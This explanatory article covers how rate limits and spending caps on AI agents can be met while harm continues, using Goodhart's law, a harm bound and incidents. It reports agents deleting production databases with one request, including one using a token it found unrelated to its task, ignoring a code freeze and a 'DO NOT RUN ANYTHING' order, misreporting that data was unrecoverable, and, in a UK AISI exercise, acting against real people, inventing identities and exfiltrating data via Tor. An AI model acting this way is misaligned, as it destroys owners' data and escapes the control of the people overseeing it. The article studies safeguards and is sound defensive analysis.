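# How rate limits and spending caps can be met while the harm continues

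## What a cap measures and what it leaves out

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as running commands, sending emails and making payments. Suppose a company puts one to work on its customer records and allows it 50 actions and $20 of spending a day. Both limits are caps. A cap limits a countable quantity for one account over a set period, called the window, and the count restarts when the window ends. A cap on the number of actions is a rate limit, and a cap on money is a spend ceiling. The company worries about lost data and angry customers rather than the number of actions, and an agent can cause plenty of both harms while staying within both caps.

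Limits like these are far older than AI agents. Governments cap how many hours truck drivers may drive, banks in the United States must report large cash transactions, and gambling regulators restrict stakes. In each case, regulators measure one thing to reduce another, and people can comply while the harm continues.

A threshold is weaker than a cap. Reaching a threshold triggers a response, such as a warning, a report or a legal duty, but the activity may continue. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), a catalogue of design patterns for agent software, combines the two in one component. The component warns when an agent's token use reaches a threshold and rejects further calls above a limit. Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, and AI companies bill by them.

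Caps and thresholds both need a monitor, a person or program that keeps the count and acts on it. *Agent Contracts* (2026) describes a program outside the agent that adds up consumption after each action and halts the run at the limit, whether or not the agent cooperates. The program can enforce limits on the number of steps or calls exactly, but it can enforce cost ceilings only approximately, because one expensive call can push the total past the ceiling before the program counts it.

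### Why people count something other than the harm

These devices count a proxy for harm, mostly for practical reasons. A program can easily count actions as they happen, and nobody disputes the total. The harm from a bad email may surface weeks later, when a customer leaves, and two honest people may estimate it differently. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a paper on agents that run computer networks, describes budgets as useful because they set a mechanical point at which an agent must stop, escalate or roll back. It gives an agent separate budgets for tool calls, tokens, time and risk. A program can measure the first three directly, but somebody has to estimate risk, which is the closest of the four to harm.

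Proxy measures like these can track their target less closely than they appear to. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes a medical case in which researchers searched patients' records for the best predictors of stroke. Accidental injuries and benign breast lumps were strong predictors, which makes no medical sense. The records identified strokes only by billing codes, and patients with more doctor visits tend to collect more codes of every kind.

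Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* distinguishes several ways a proxy can relate to its goal, and two of them fit the company's caps. A subset proxy covers only part of what matters. The $20 ceiling is one, because it limits wasted money but leaves out the company's other possible losses. A correlated proxy covers nothing that matters in itself and is useful only while it moves together with something that does. The cap of 50 actions is one, at least for lost data. The same cap suits other purposes much better. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends rate limits and quotas to prevent system overload and unnecessary costs, and for overload the number of requests is very nearly the problem itself. The trouble starts when someone relies on a cap to protect customers even though engineers chose it to protect a server.

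### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The best-known warning about proxies comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation, and many set targets for some measure of the money supply as an easier intermediate step. Each country tended to pick the measure that had so far shown the steadiest relation to national income. By 1975 many of those relations had broken down, and the breakdowns looked worst for the measures the banks had picked. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". His later encyclopedia entry, which a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), describes the remark as a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. According to the entry, the regularity collapses because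 a target gives the people under control a reason to change their behaviour to meet it, and gives the authorities a reason to tolerate the manipulation so that they can claim success.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, came to a harsher conclusion in a 1976 paper, reprinted as Campbell (2011). He proposed two "pessimistic laws": the more weight a social indicator carries in decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". His evidence is, as he admits, mostly anecdotal. When politicians judged police departments by the share of crimes they solved, some officers put off recording a complaint until they had solved it. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, probably including some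 he had not committed.

The best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was restating a claim from Hoskin's *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (1996) that every measure which becomes a target "becomes a bad measure".

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits the law into four mechanisms. In its model, a regulator cares about a goal but can observe only a metric, and permits the states of the world in which the metric reaches some minimum. A cap works the same way, except that it permits the states in which a count stays at or below a maximum. The paper's examples concern wind speeds and school tests, but a counterpart to each mechanism is easy to find among rate limits and spending caps.

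Regressional Goodhart occurs when a metric equals the goal plus some random error, so selecting on the metric also selects on the error. For example, a company that keeps only the agents with the fewest actions a day will keep some that do little and some whose few actions happen to be large. Any inexact metric has this problem. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) and *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) work out how the amount of damage depends on how common very large errors are.

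Extremal Goodhart occurs when a metric moves outside the range in which anyone has observed its relation to the outcome. Logs from ordinary days, when each agent takes a hundred or more small actions, may show damage rising steadily with the number of actions. But they don't show whether that relation holds under a cap of three actions, when an agent can finish only the jobs that a single bulk command will do.

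In causal Goodhart, the regulator limits a number that is correlated with the harm but leaves the cause in place. For example, long runs and damage may occur together because unclear instructions cause both. If a company stops every run at 50 actions, the instructions are still unclear, and the first 50 actions still cause damage.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. For example, a bank customer who wants to avoid a report on a large cash deposit makes several small deposits instead. This is a case of splitting, which means dividing an activity among transactions, accounts or time windows so that each part stays under the limit.

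### An upper bound on the harm

Simple counting bounds the harm that can happen while everyone obeys a cap. The bound is meant for comparing one limit with another and is not a published theorem.

Take one account in one window. The cap allows it at most C counted units. If the most harm that any unit can do is r, the account does at most C × r of harm in that window, and over T windows at most T × C × r. With K accounts the total is at most K × T × C × r. Some actions never enter the count at all, and the harm from those is U. So:

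harm ≤ K × T × C × r + U

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the company's agent |
|---|---|---|
| K | Number of accounts, vehicles, pharmacies or sessions that each have their own cap | 1 |
| T | Number of windows | 1 day |
| C | The cap | 50 actions, or $20 |
| r | The most harm that one counted unit can do | Depends on the agent's permissions |
| U | Harm from actions outside the count | 0, for simplicity |

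The cap fixes only C. Opening more accounts raises K. Waiting raises T, and if a cap of 50 actions a day resets at midnight, an agent can take 50 just before midnight and 50 just after, for a total of 100 in a few minutes. Packing more into each unit raises r. The Soviet magazine *Krokodil* supposedly once ran a cartoon of a nail factory that met its target, set in tons, by making one gigantic nail. An agent can similarly stay within a limit on the number of actions by taking one very large action.

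Moving the activity to where nobody counts it is called displacement, and it raises U. Hood and Piotrowska's *Goodhart’s Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers* describes how British officials responded to their own government's controls on public spending with what it calls creative categorization. They put spending in whichever category was treated more leniently, including by moving it off the public balance sheet altogether. None of this was clearly illegal, and the officials did not have to invent any numbers.

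The bound assumes that one can assign harm to single units and add it up. But actions can combine, as when an agent copies a password in one step and uses it in another. One can handle this by assigning the whole harm to the step that completes it, but r must then be large enough to cover such combinations. The bound is also only a maximum, and the harm on an ordinary day may be far below it.

For a cap on actions, r is the harm of the worst single action the agent can take. Lowering the cap from 50 to 1 divides the bound on harm by 50, but the cap can't go any lower without stopping the agent from acting at all, and a single allowed action could still be the worst one.

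For a spending cap, r is the harm of an action divided by its price. As the price falls toward zero, r grows without limit. An action that costs nothing doesn't count toward the cap and belongs in U.

Suppose the agent sends 49 emails in a day, each doing $1 of harm by irritating a customer, and its fiftieth action deletes a database, which costs the company $500,000. The day's harm is $500,049. If each action costs a tenth of a cent, the agent has spent five cents and obeyed both caps. *Bounded Loops* (2026) cites a similar case from July 2025, in which an agent deleted a production database during a code freeze that it had acknowledged.

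In the worst case, the cap of 50 actions allows one agent to make 50 deletions in a day, each doing $500,000 of harm, for a total of $25 million. For ten agents over 30 days, the total is $7.5 billion. At a tenth of a cent per deletion, the $20 spend ceiling alone would allow 20,000 deletions a day, or $10 billion of harm. When both caps are in force, the smaller figure applies, so the spend ceiling adds no protection against this harm.

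The $25 million figure assumes that the company has 50 databases worth $500,000 each for the agent to delete. If it has only one, and nothing else the agent can do costs more than $1, the true maximum is $500,049 and the bound is about fifty times too high. The bound still shows that the danger lies in the permission to delete. If the company tightens the cap from 50 actions to 10, one deletion and nine emails cost it $500,009, only $40 less than the earlier maximum. If it instead removes the agent's permission to delete and keeps the cap at 50, r drops to $1 and the bound drops to $50 a day.

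A spending cap works much better when the harm grows with the amount spent. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) reports experiments in which AI agents placed orders along a supply chain. An agent that ran out of stock might order far too much, and the surge would spread to suppliers upstream. The experimenters gave each agent a fixed budget that its orders could not exceed. With Qwen-3 4B, a small language model that already did the job well, the budget cut total supply-chain costs by a further 3%, a modest gain. The budget helped because an order costs money in proportion to its size, so an agent cannot do much of this harm while spending very little.

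### Poor proxies and broken ones

The cap of 50 actions was a poor proxy for data loss from the start, so the deleted database is not an example of Goodhart's law. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, points out that the law concerns real regularities, not spurious ones, and that these hold under the institutions of a particular period and depend heavily on them. Nobody had established that the number of an agent's actions tracks data loss, so there was no regularity to collapse. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition does not fit either, because it requires optimisation to cause the collapse, and the agent in the example was not optimising against anything. Strathern's version makes the case easy to mistake for an example of the law, because it keeps the word "measure" but drops the statistical regularity.

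A proxy can also start out accurate and fail once people adjust to the cap. Suppose the company had first kept logs for a year and found that damage ran at about $1 per action, never much more. It then sets its cap at 50 actions a day. One team's agent needs 200, so the team rewrites the agent's tools until a single call does the work of ten. The agent now makes 20 calls a day, a 90% drop, but the damage is still about $200 a day, so harm per counted action has risen from $1 to $10. This is Goodhart's law in the strict sense, because the team's adjustment to the cap destroyed a real relation between the number of actions and the damage.

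A poor proxy has a large r or a large U in the inequality on the day the cap takes effect. A broken proxy starts with both small, but the cap then causes K, T, r or U to grow. If the proxy is poor, the company should count something else or restrict the dangerous action directly. If it is broken, the original choice was sensible, and the company should close the route that people found around the cap, or replace the measure once it no longer works.

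Telling the two apart takes a record from before the cap, and often there isn't one. Hood and Piotrowska make this point about spending categories. If a category existed before anyone had a reason to misreport it, there are figures from before and after the incentive appeared, though they are no longer comparable. If the incentive arrived with the category, it affects the reported figures from the first day. Similarly, a company that starts logging its agents' actions on the day it caps them has no record of what they did without the cap.

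Pressure on an incomplete proxy does not always make things worse. In a numerical example from Neth, two things matter equally, say happiness and beauty. Total value is their sum, and limited resources force a choice between them. Someone who can measure only happiness pushes it to its maximum of about 4.25, and beauty falls to its minimum of zero. The total falls from 6 to 4.25 if both started at 3, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if both started at 2. The proxy is equally incomplete in both cases, but there was more to lose in the first. Likewise, a cap that drives people onto uncounted routes may still leave everyone better off if little harm can be done through those routes.

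### Binding caps and bunching

All of this pressure depends on the cap stopping someone from doing what they would otherwise do. An agent that needs 30 actions a day works the same way under a cap of 50 as under no cap, so its owner has no reason to rewrite the tools. The Spectator's *Lawgiver returns* (1986) made this point as a joke about sterling M3, a measure of the British money supply that had been the textbook example of Goodhart's law. The Chancellor had just given it a target that the magazine thought ludicrous. Since everyone would ignore the target, the magazine expected the statistic to become "as good as gold".

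A cap that never binds cannot reduce harm. On the day the database was lost, the agent had spent five cents of its $20 spending cap. The cap on actions would have stopped only a fifty-first action, and by then the database was gone. In the supply-chain experiments, by contrast, the budget held the agent back just when a stockout prompted an enormous order and the harm was about to happen.

One sign that a cap binds is bunching, an unusual number of cases just under the limit. Thomas and Uminsky cite a list of ways Soviet production targets were gamed, which Bevan and Hood compiled for a study of English health care. The list includes the crowding of results towards a target, which it calls threshold effects. As an invented example, suppose the company's logs show about 20 agent-days at every count from 40 to 60, or 200 days in all above 50. After a cap of 50 is introduced, counts from 40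 to 48 still have about 20 days each, but 49 and 50 have 120 each. The surplus of 200 days at those two counts is a fair estimate of how many days the cap affected.

The surplus doesn't show how the agents' owners responded on those 200 days. Some may have let the work stop at 50 actions, while others may have continued from a second account or packed more into each action. The pile at 49 and 50 would look the same in each case. A lack of bunching is also ambiguous, because the cap may be too high to affect anyone, or people may have learned to stay well below it to avoid attention.

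Finding out what happened to the harm requires measuring it separately from the count. Bevan and Hood's study, as Thomas and Uminsky report it, had both measures for emergency departments in England, which faced a target for waiting times in the 2000s. Some hospitals met the target by making patients wait outside in queues of ambulances, or by putting stretchers in hallways and calling them beds. Official figures showed that hospitals saw 90% of patients within four hours, but in a survey of patients, 69% said they had been seen in that time.

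## One permitted action: AI agents that deleted databases

In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS with a single request. PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use to handle reservations, payments and vehicles. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post that the company's founder, Jer Crane, published the day after the deletion, gives the fullest account.

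### How one request deleted PocketOS's data

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system where programmers test changes before making them in the live version, called production. PocketOS rented its storage from Railway, a cloud provider.

During a routine task, the agent found that some login details did not match what the system expected. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a block of storage that works like a disk drive. To do that it needed an access token, a string of characters that programs use as a password, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains, and says he did not know it could also delete volumes. The agent sent Railway a single request containing the token and the volume's identifier. Railway's system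 deleted the volume without asking for confirmation, which by Crane's account took nine seconds.

The volume held the production database. It also held the backups, because Railway stored a volume's backups on the volume itself. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers arriving to collect their cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

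More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* and the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describe a 30-hour outage, but Crane used the figure for how long he had waited for an answer. By the time he finished his post, he had restored the old backup, and his customers were working again with three months of records missing. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

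Sources also differ on the date of the deletion. The OECD files the case under 27 April, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* gives 24 April. Crane's account fits the earlier date, because he says the deletion happened on a Friday, the day after a Railway announcement of 23 April.

In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume, and that Railway's system carried out the request immediately. Crane is the only source for the token's purpose, the unrelated file and the nine seconds.

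The evidence for why the deletion happened is weaker. When Crane asked the agent afterwards, it answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. A language model generates such an explanation after the event, as it does any other text, so the explanation may not describe what led to the action. The guess would explain the events, but nobody has independently confirmed it.

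Crane blamed Cursor and, even more, Railway. Computing reports that many users on X replied that PocketOS was also at fault for trusting an agent with critical work. When Tom's Hardware wrote about the recovery, it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

### What a cap would have changed

Nobody reports that PocketOS or Railway had capped the agent's actions, and Crane complains that Railway had no rate limit on deletions. Suppose Railway had allowed each customer one deletion a day. The agent would have stayed within that limit, and PocketOS would have lost the same data. In the inequality, K, T and C would all have been 1, and the bound on the harm would have been r, the damage from the worst single action.

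A cap on all the agent's actions would have had to stop it before it sent the request. By then the agent had worked on its task and searched for a token. These are ordinary steps for a coding agent, so a cap low enough to interrupt them would make it nearly useless. A cap of zero deletions would have worked, but that is a ban, which doesn't require counting actions.

Crane also complains that Railway had no "cooldown" for destructive operations. That could mean a delay between a request and the deletion, which would have saved the data, or a delay between successive deletions, which would not have helped because the agent made only one. Railway already had a 48-hour delay before deletion when someone deleted a volume through its website, but not when a program sent the request directly, as the agent did.

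Railway closed this gap within about a week. In *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, it announced that volumes deleted by direct request would also remain recoverable for 48 hours. An agent can still send the same request with the same token, and it would still count as one action. But if somebody notices within those 48 hours, the owner can now restore the volume, so the harm would be perhaps an hour of disruption rather than the loss of three months of records.

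### Replit and the ignored code freeze

The code-freeze deletion of July 2025 happened on Replit, a service where people build apps by describing them to an AI agent. Jason Lemkin, a technology investor and founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was using the agent to build an app around a database of business contacts. He had been working on it for nine days, according to a Fast Company article quoted in the university blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The agent then deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, as Fortune reported.

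During a code freeze, nobody is supposed to change the live system. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page adds that the agent had received repeated instructions to make no changes. A freeze is a cap of zero on changes, which should have protected the data, but this one seems to have existed only as an instruction, with no program to block the commands. PocketOS had the same weakness. Crane had given Cursor explicit safety rules, and he concludes that rules in a prompt are only advisory, so the systems that carry out an agent's requests must enforce them.

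Fortune mentions several unauthorized commands but gives no number, so it isn't clear whether a very low cap would have interrupted them. In its apology the agent wrote that it had destroyed months of work "in seconds", but its statements about the incident are poor evidence. It also told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back, but he then recovered the data himself. The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation already described the rollback feature.

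PocketOS's data was also recoverable all along. Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps off-site disaster backups for every customer, but that the agent's request made them look unavailable in Railway's interface. So both owners believed for a time that they had lost data that still existed. The backups preserved PocketOS's data, but Crane and his customers still did a great deal of emergency work before it was recovered.

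### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

An agent can also commit serious misconduct in few actions without deleting anything. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a hacking exercise on simulated networks 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of those runs went outside the exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. Of the 19 such actions AISI counted, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, but a human maintainer refused to approve it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

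These figures don't show how often agents behave like this in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, so they are not 19 independent events.

A cap would not count these as 19 units either, since something like creating a false identity probably takes an agent many commands. But a hacking exercise involves a large number of commands anyway, so a monitor that only counted them would have had little reason to single these out. AISI's security team instead noticed the kind of traffic. The behaviour started on 25 July, and on 28 July the team saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped every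 run within an hour of the alert.

### Making a single action less harmful

If one action can cause most of the harm, it is useful to ask what that action can do. Four kinds of protection affect the answer, and each has a drawback.

Narrow permissions stop the action from happening at all. Abdelwahab says that Railway already offered tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment within a project. PocketOS's token covered the entire account, and he admits that Railway's sign-up flow for tokens made the broadest kind the easiest to get. A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion. Abdelwahab's list contradicts Crane's claim that tokens could not be narrowed at all, but part of Crane's complaint is still valid. Apart from a system for third-party apps, the options on the list restrict where a token works, not what it can do there. Crane needed his token to manage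 domains. If those domains belonged to production, a token limited to production could presumably still have deleted the production volume.

Narrow permissions require somebody to work out what each job needs. If they allow too little, the agent stops halfway and waits for a person, who may then grant far too much to avoid another interruption. Replit made this decision for its users by separating development from production databases, a change that was in beta within days of the incident, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. According to Replit's documentation, the agent now works on the development database while the published app uses the production one. The documentation also warns that development data may be incomplete or consist of samples, so a change that works there could still fail on the live data. Separation also depends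 on which credentials the agent can reach. The PocketOS agent was working in staging, but the token gave it access to production.

Delayed deletion leaves the permission in place but makes the action reversible. In an earlier engineering post, Abdelwahab explained that a program at Railway marks the volume and schedules the real deletion for 48 hours later. Someone has to notice before then. Crane noticed almost immediately, but if an agent deletes a volume on a Friday afternoon and the office is empty until Monday, the 48 hours run out on Sunday.

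Keeping deleted data also makes software more complicated. The programmer Simon Willison summarises an argument by the engineer Brandur Leach against marking individual records as deleted while leaving them in the table. Every query then has to skip the marked records, and a programmer who forgets this will show users data that should be gone. Leach prefers to move deleted records to a separate table. His objection applies less to Railway's delay, which covers entire volumes, but Railway still has to store the data for two more days. Customers who want sensitive records destroyed immediately may also dislike the wait. A delay helps only with actions that the provider can hold back, and AISI's agents sent messages to real people, which can't be taken back once they have been read.

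Separate backups help even when a deletion is final, provided that the same action can't reach them. The deletion could reach PocketOS's backups because they were stored on the volume they were meant to protect. Railway has since delayed the deletion of backups as well. By September it had also added commands for restoring a database to an earlier moment, which Railway's *Changelog #0306* (2026) presents as tools for both people and agents. The same group of commands manages volume backups and their schedules, so an agent with broad access might be able to interfere with the backups too. Keeping backups under different credentials would be safer, but it adds administrative work. Storage also costs money. Replit meters the history it keeps for production databases, and this history grows with the amount of data that changes. A company can save money by making backups less often, but it then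 loses more data when it has to restore one.

The last protection is approval by a person before an irreversible step. Crane wants providers to demand a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, for example by text message or email. Typing a word into a box is weaker because an agent can do that too. Replit's documentation, for example, tells users to type "restore" before they replace a database with a backup, which only makes a hasty person stop and think. An emailed confirmation has the same flaw if the agent can read the mailbox.

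People also tire of approving things. If the company from the earlier example required approval for all 50 of its agent's daily actions, an employee would see 1,000 requests in 20 working days, and perhaps one of them would be dangerous. By the time it appeared, the employee would probably have stopped reading. This approval fatigue can leave a company with an approval for every action but no real review. A reader's comment under Tom's Hardware's article on the recovery claims that the new generation of users set their agents to confirm everything automatically. That is only an anecdote, but automatic confirmation would be a natural response to 50 requests a day.

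One remedy is to require approval only for irreversible actions, and undo functions reduce how many there are. Railway's new restore commands, for instance, create a separate copy of the database and leave the original alone, so a mistaken restore does little damage and hardly needs approval. But someone must still list the irreversible actions in advance, and can miss some. The rule that the PocketOS agent quoted in its explanation forbade destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, but did not cover storage volumes.

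Approval worked in AISI's most serious case because a person read the malicious code and rejected it. But the agent had invented several identities to pressure that person. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

### Where count limits still help

None of the changes that Railway and Replit announced after the deletions limits the number of actions. This makes sense for deletions that take one request, but agents can also do harm through repetition. Abdelwahab writes that an agent that makes a mistake tends to keep going and sometimes makes things worse while trying to fix it. He gives no figures. An agent stuck in a loop may repeat a failing step hundreds of times, overloading a server or running up a bill. A cap ends the loop at a known point.

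Caps can also work when an agent ignores instructions. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the order, then ran more commands. A limit enforced by separate software would have stopped those commands, but only after the agent had used up its allowance, so a user who wants an immediate halt also needs a working off switch.

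Caps are most useful when the harm comes in small pieces and someone is watching. Suppose an agent deletes customer records one at a time, taking nine seconds over each. Without a cap, it would delete 10,000 records in 25 hours. If the company noticed after three days, about as long as AISI took to notice its own incident, a cap of 50 deletions a day would have limited the loss to 150 records.

A cap can also support an undo function. Suppose a company has 40 volumes on a service that keeps deleted volumes recoverable for 48 hours. Without a cap, an agent could mark all 40 for deletion in a few minutes, and an employee would have to find and restore every one within that period. With a cap of one deletion per calendar day, no more than three volumes can be awaiting permanent deletion at any moment.

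## Spending ceilings on AI agents

A spending cap can stop an agent before it runs up a large bill, because that usually takes thousands of requests, whereas deleting a database can take only one. At one unnamed company, an accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 calls to outside software in less than an hour, running up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupting business transactions that were under way. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) takes the case from the *AI Risk and Resilience* report by Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google. At an average of about $3.30 per call, a $1,000 ceiling would have stopped the agent after about 300 calls, or little more than a minute, if a program had kept the total up to date.

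### How software enforces a ceiling

The program that enforces a spending ceiling often sits between the agent and the company that sells the model. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway of this kind at PayPal that more than 12,000 developers use. When a request arrives, the gateway identifies the caller and compares the caller's recorded spending with the budget. If there is money left, it passes the request to the model. After the model answers, the gateway calculates the cost of the call and adds it to the recorded spending.

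The cost is a simple sum. The gateway multiplies the number of tokens of each kind by the price for that kind and adds up the results:

cost = n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + …

The main kinds of tokens are input, which the model reads, and output, which it writes. Suppose input costs $3 per million tokens and output $15 per million. A call that reads 100,000 tokens and writes 2,000 costs 30 cents plus 3 cents, or 33 cents. Under the $20 ceiling from the earlier example, an agent that makes such calls one after another has spent $19.80 after 60 of them. The gateway allows the 61st call because the total is still below $20, then refuses the 62nd because the total has reached $20.13.

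A new budget in PayPal's gateway counts spending that the gateway has already recorded in the same window, so a monthly budget that starts on the 20th includes the first 19 days. PayPal tests new budgets in a "shadow mode", in which the gateway logs errors and decisions but does not enforce them. This keeps a badly written budget from cutting off the whole company, but it also means users can still exceed the budget during the test.

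### Calls already under way

The extra 13 cents was spent because the gateway received the price of the last call only after paying for it. According to *Agent Contracts*, the provider usually reports total use only at the end of an answer, even when the model sends it piece by piece. In one of the paper's trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor halted it.

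The overrun can be larger when an agent makes several calls at once, because they can all pass the check before the gateway records the cost of any of them. Suppose the ceiling is B, at most m calls run at the same time, and no call costs more than c. Then:

total spending < B + m × c

The gateway admits a call if the recorded total is below the ceiling, but that total can leave out calls still in progress. Spending is therefore only guaranteed to stay below the ceiling plus the cost of all the calls that can run at once. With ten calls at a time and 33 cents per call, a $20 ceiling keeps spending below $23.30, and the excess hardly matters. With 100 calls at a time and $5 per call, the same ceiling guarantees only that spending stays below $520.

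*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) tests a stricter method, which sets money aside before each call. The program estimates the most the call could cost and subtracts that amount from the budget. If too little is left, it refuses the call. After the call, it returns any unused money to the budget. In a test with a cap of two cents, five existing tools overspent in all 30 of their runs, while Khan's tool never did.

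The method works only if the estimate is high enough and the provider enforces the caller's maximum answer length. Reasoning models do not meet the second condition, because they write hidden intermediate steps before they answer. Providers charge for this hidden text, but the maximum does not cover it. For these models, Khan recommends relying mainly on the provider's controls over reasoning and treating the reservation as a backup.

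High estimates can also block calls that the agent could afford. Khan's default method sets aside four to six times what calls actually cost. If an agent has 30 cents left and the program reserves 50 cents for a call that would cost ten, the program refuses the call. Counting the tokens more exactly nearly removes this problem but delays each call by roughly one to two seconds.

Programmers often limit the number of calls or rounds instead of the spending, but that doesn't limit the price of each call. When Khan measured such limits against a cap of about half a cent, spending on one of Anthropic's models reached almost 14 times the cap.

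Limits on rounds can still save a lot of money. In an experiment reported in *Agent Contracts*, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and another reviewed it. With a budget of 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds, the agents used 90% fewer tokens than with no token budget and up to six rounds. They solved 53% of the problems instead of 60%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in a sample this size.

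However, the token budget cannot have stopped any of those runs. The budgeted runs used 3,461 tokens on average, and a single run stopped at 50,000 would have made the variance about three times as large as the paper reports. The saving must have come from the lower limit on rounds or from the prompts, which told the agents how much they had left.

### Alerts and late bills

Some budgets only send a warning when spending reaches a set amount. Jesse Davies, an AI consultant in Australia, had a budget of about $7 on his Google Cloud account, but it did not block requests, and he woke up to a bill of about $18,400. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget*, which is based on Davies's own description of events, reports that an attacker sent more than 60,000 requests overnight using a forgotten key from a project he had published.

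The spending also passed a separate cap of $1,400. Tech & Business, summarising the story, reports that an account upgrade took effect when spending crossed $1,000, and that Davies no longer has to pay the charge. If the upgrade also raised his limit, the attacker loosened the cap by spending more.

Even a ceiling that blocks requests can act too late if it relies on the provider's bill. *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (Wiggers, InfoQ, 2026) reports that cloud billing runs about a day behind spending. In one case, attackers stole a three-person agency's access keys and used them to run Anthropic's Claude, which led to a $14,000 bill for a single day. In another, an agent set up $6,531 worth of oversized computing equipment in 24 hours. A ceiling based on a day-old total could have allowed all of this spending.

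The loss from a delay is roughly the rate of spending multiplied by the length of the delay. *Agent Contracts* opens with a second-hand story of two agents that kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up $47,000. At that rate, a report that arrives a day late costs the owner about another $4,300. The accounting agent in Mandiant's case spent about $50,000 an hour, so a day's delay at that rate would cost $1.2 million.

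Thieves can spend even faster. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that an attacker with stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges. Someone who checked the bill every morning could have missed the theft until it was over.

InfoQ therefore recommends alerts triggered by actions, such as starting a new machine or calling a model, rather than by the bill. It also recommends rules that stop an agent's account from renting large machines or calling models it doesn't need. These rules limit how expensive any single action can be, so they help even when nobody is watching the total.

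A company might still prefer an alert to a hard stop, because a hard stop can do damage too. A ceiling would have ended the accounting agent's loop, but it would also have halted any legitimate payment the agent was handling. Eilon Cohen, a security specialist quoted by ReversingLabs, warns that a loop or an attack can exhaust a budget and degrade the service for everyone else. Even with a hard ceiling, an attacker may be able to use up the day's budget early and shut down the service. A company can reduce this risk by setting an alert at $15 and a stop at $20, but the alert helps only if the agent spends slowly enough for someone to respond in time.

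### A catalogue of 63 overruns

Khan's reservation tool grew out of a catalogue of budget overruns collected from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. Khan selected 21 popular open-source projects for building or running agents that either offered a budget or token limit or had a report of runaway costs, and searched their fault reports for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway". Khan kept 110 of the 167 candidates, which dated from 2023 to 2026. Only 63 of the 110 are confirmed incidents in which a user reported an overrun. The rest are 28 gaps that the projects' developers acknowledged, 14 requests for budget features and five borderline cases.

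The catalogue shows that the problem recurs in projects that different people built. It can't show how common overruns are, because Khan chose projects partly because they had them. It also leaves out closed products such as Cursor. As a check, Khan looked at 20 projects chosen by popularity alone and found similar reports in 12, although only one person classified those reports.

The losses are mostly small compared with those reported in the press. The worst confirmed case cost one user about $2,150, and a user of Anthropic's coding agent lost $235 in four days. SC Media's *AI security's cost bottleneck isn't tokens* repeats a claim from Axios that a company accidentally spent $500 million on Claude in one month because it had set no limits for its employees. That figure is anecdotal because the claim includes neither the company's name nor a bill.

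Khan sorts all 110 entries, including those that are not confirmed incidents, into eight kinds:

| Kind of failure | Entries |
|---|---|
| An agent or program keeps retrying | 27 |
| Costs are missing or hard to see | 22 |
| The text that the model must read keeps growing | 13 |
| Stored data multiplies the cost | 13 |
| The software has no overall budget feature | 12 |
| An agent delegates to others and the spending multiplies | 11 |
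| The software silently drops settings meant for the provider | 6 |
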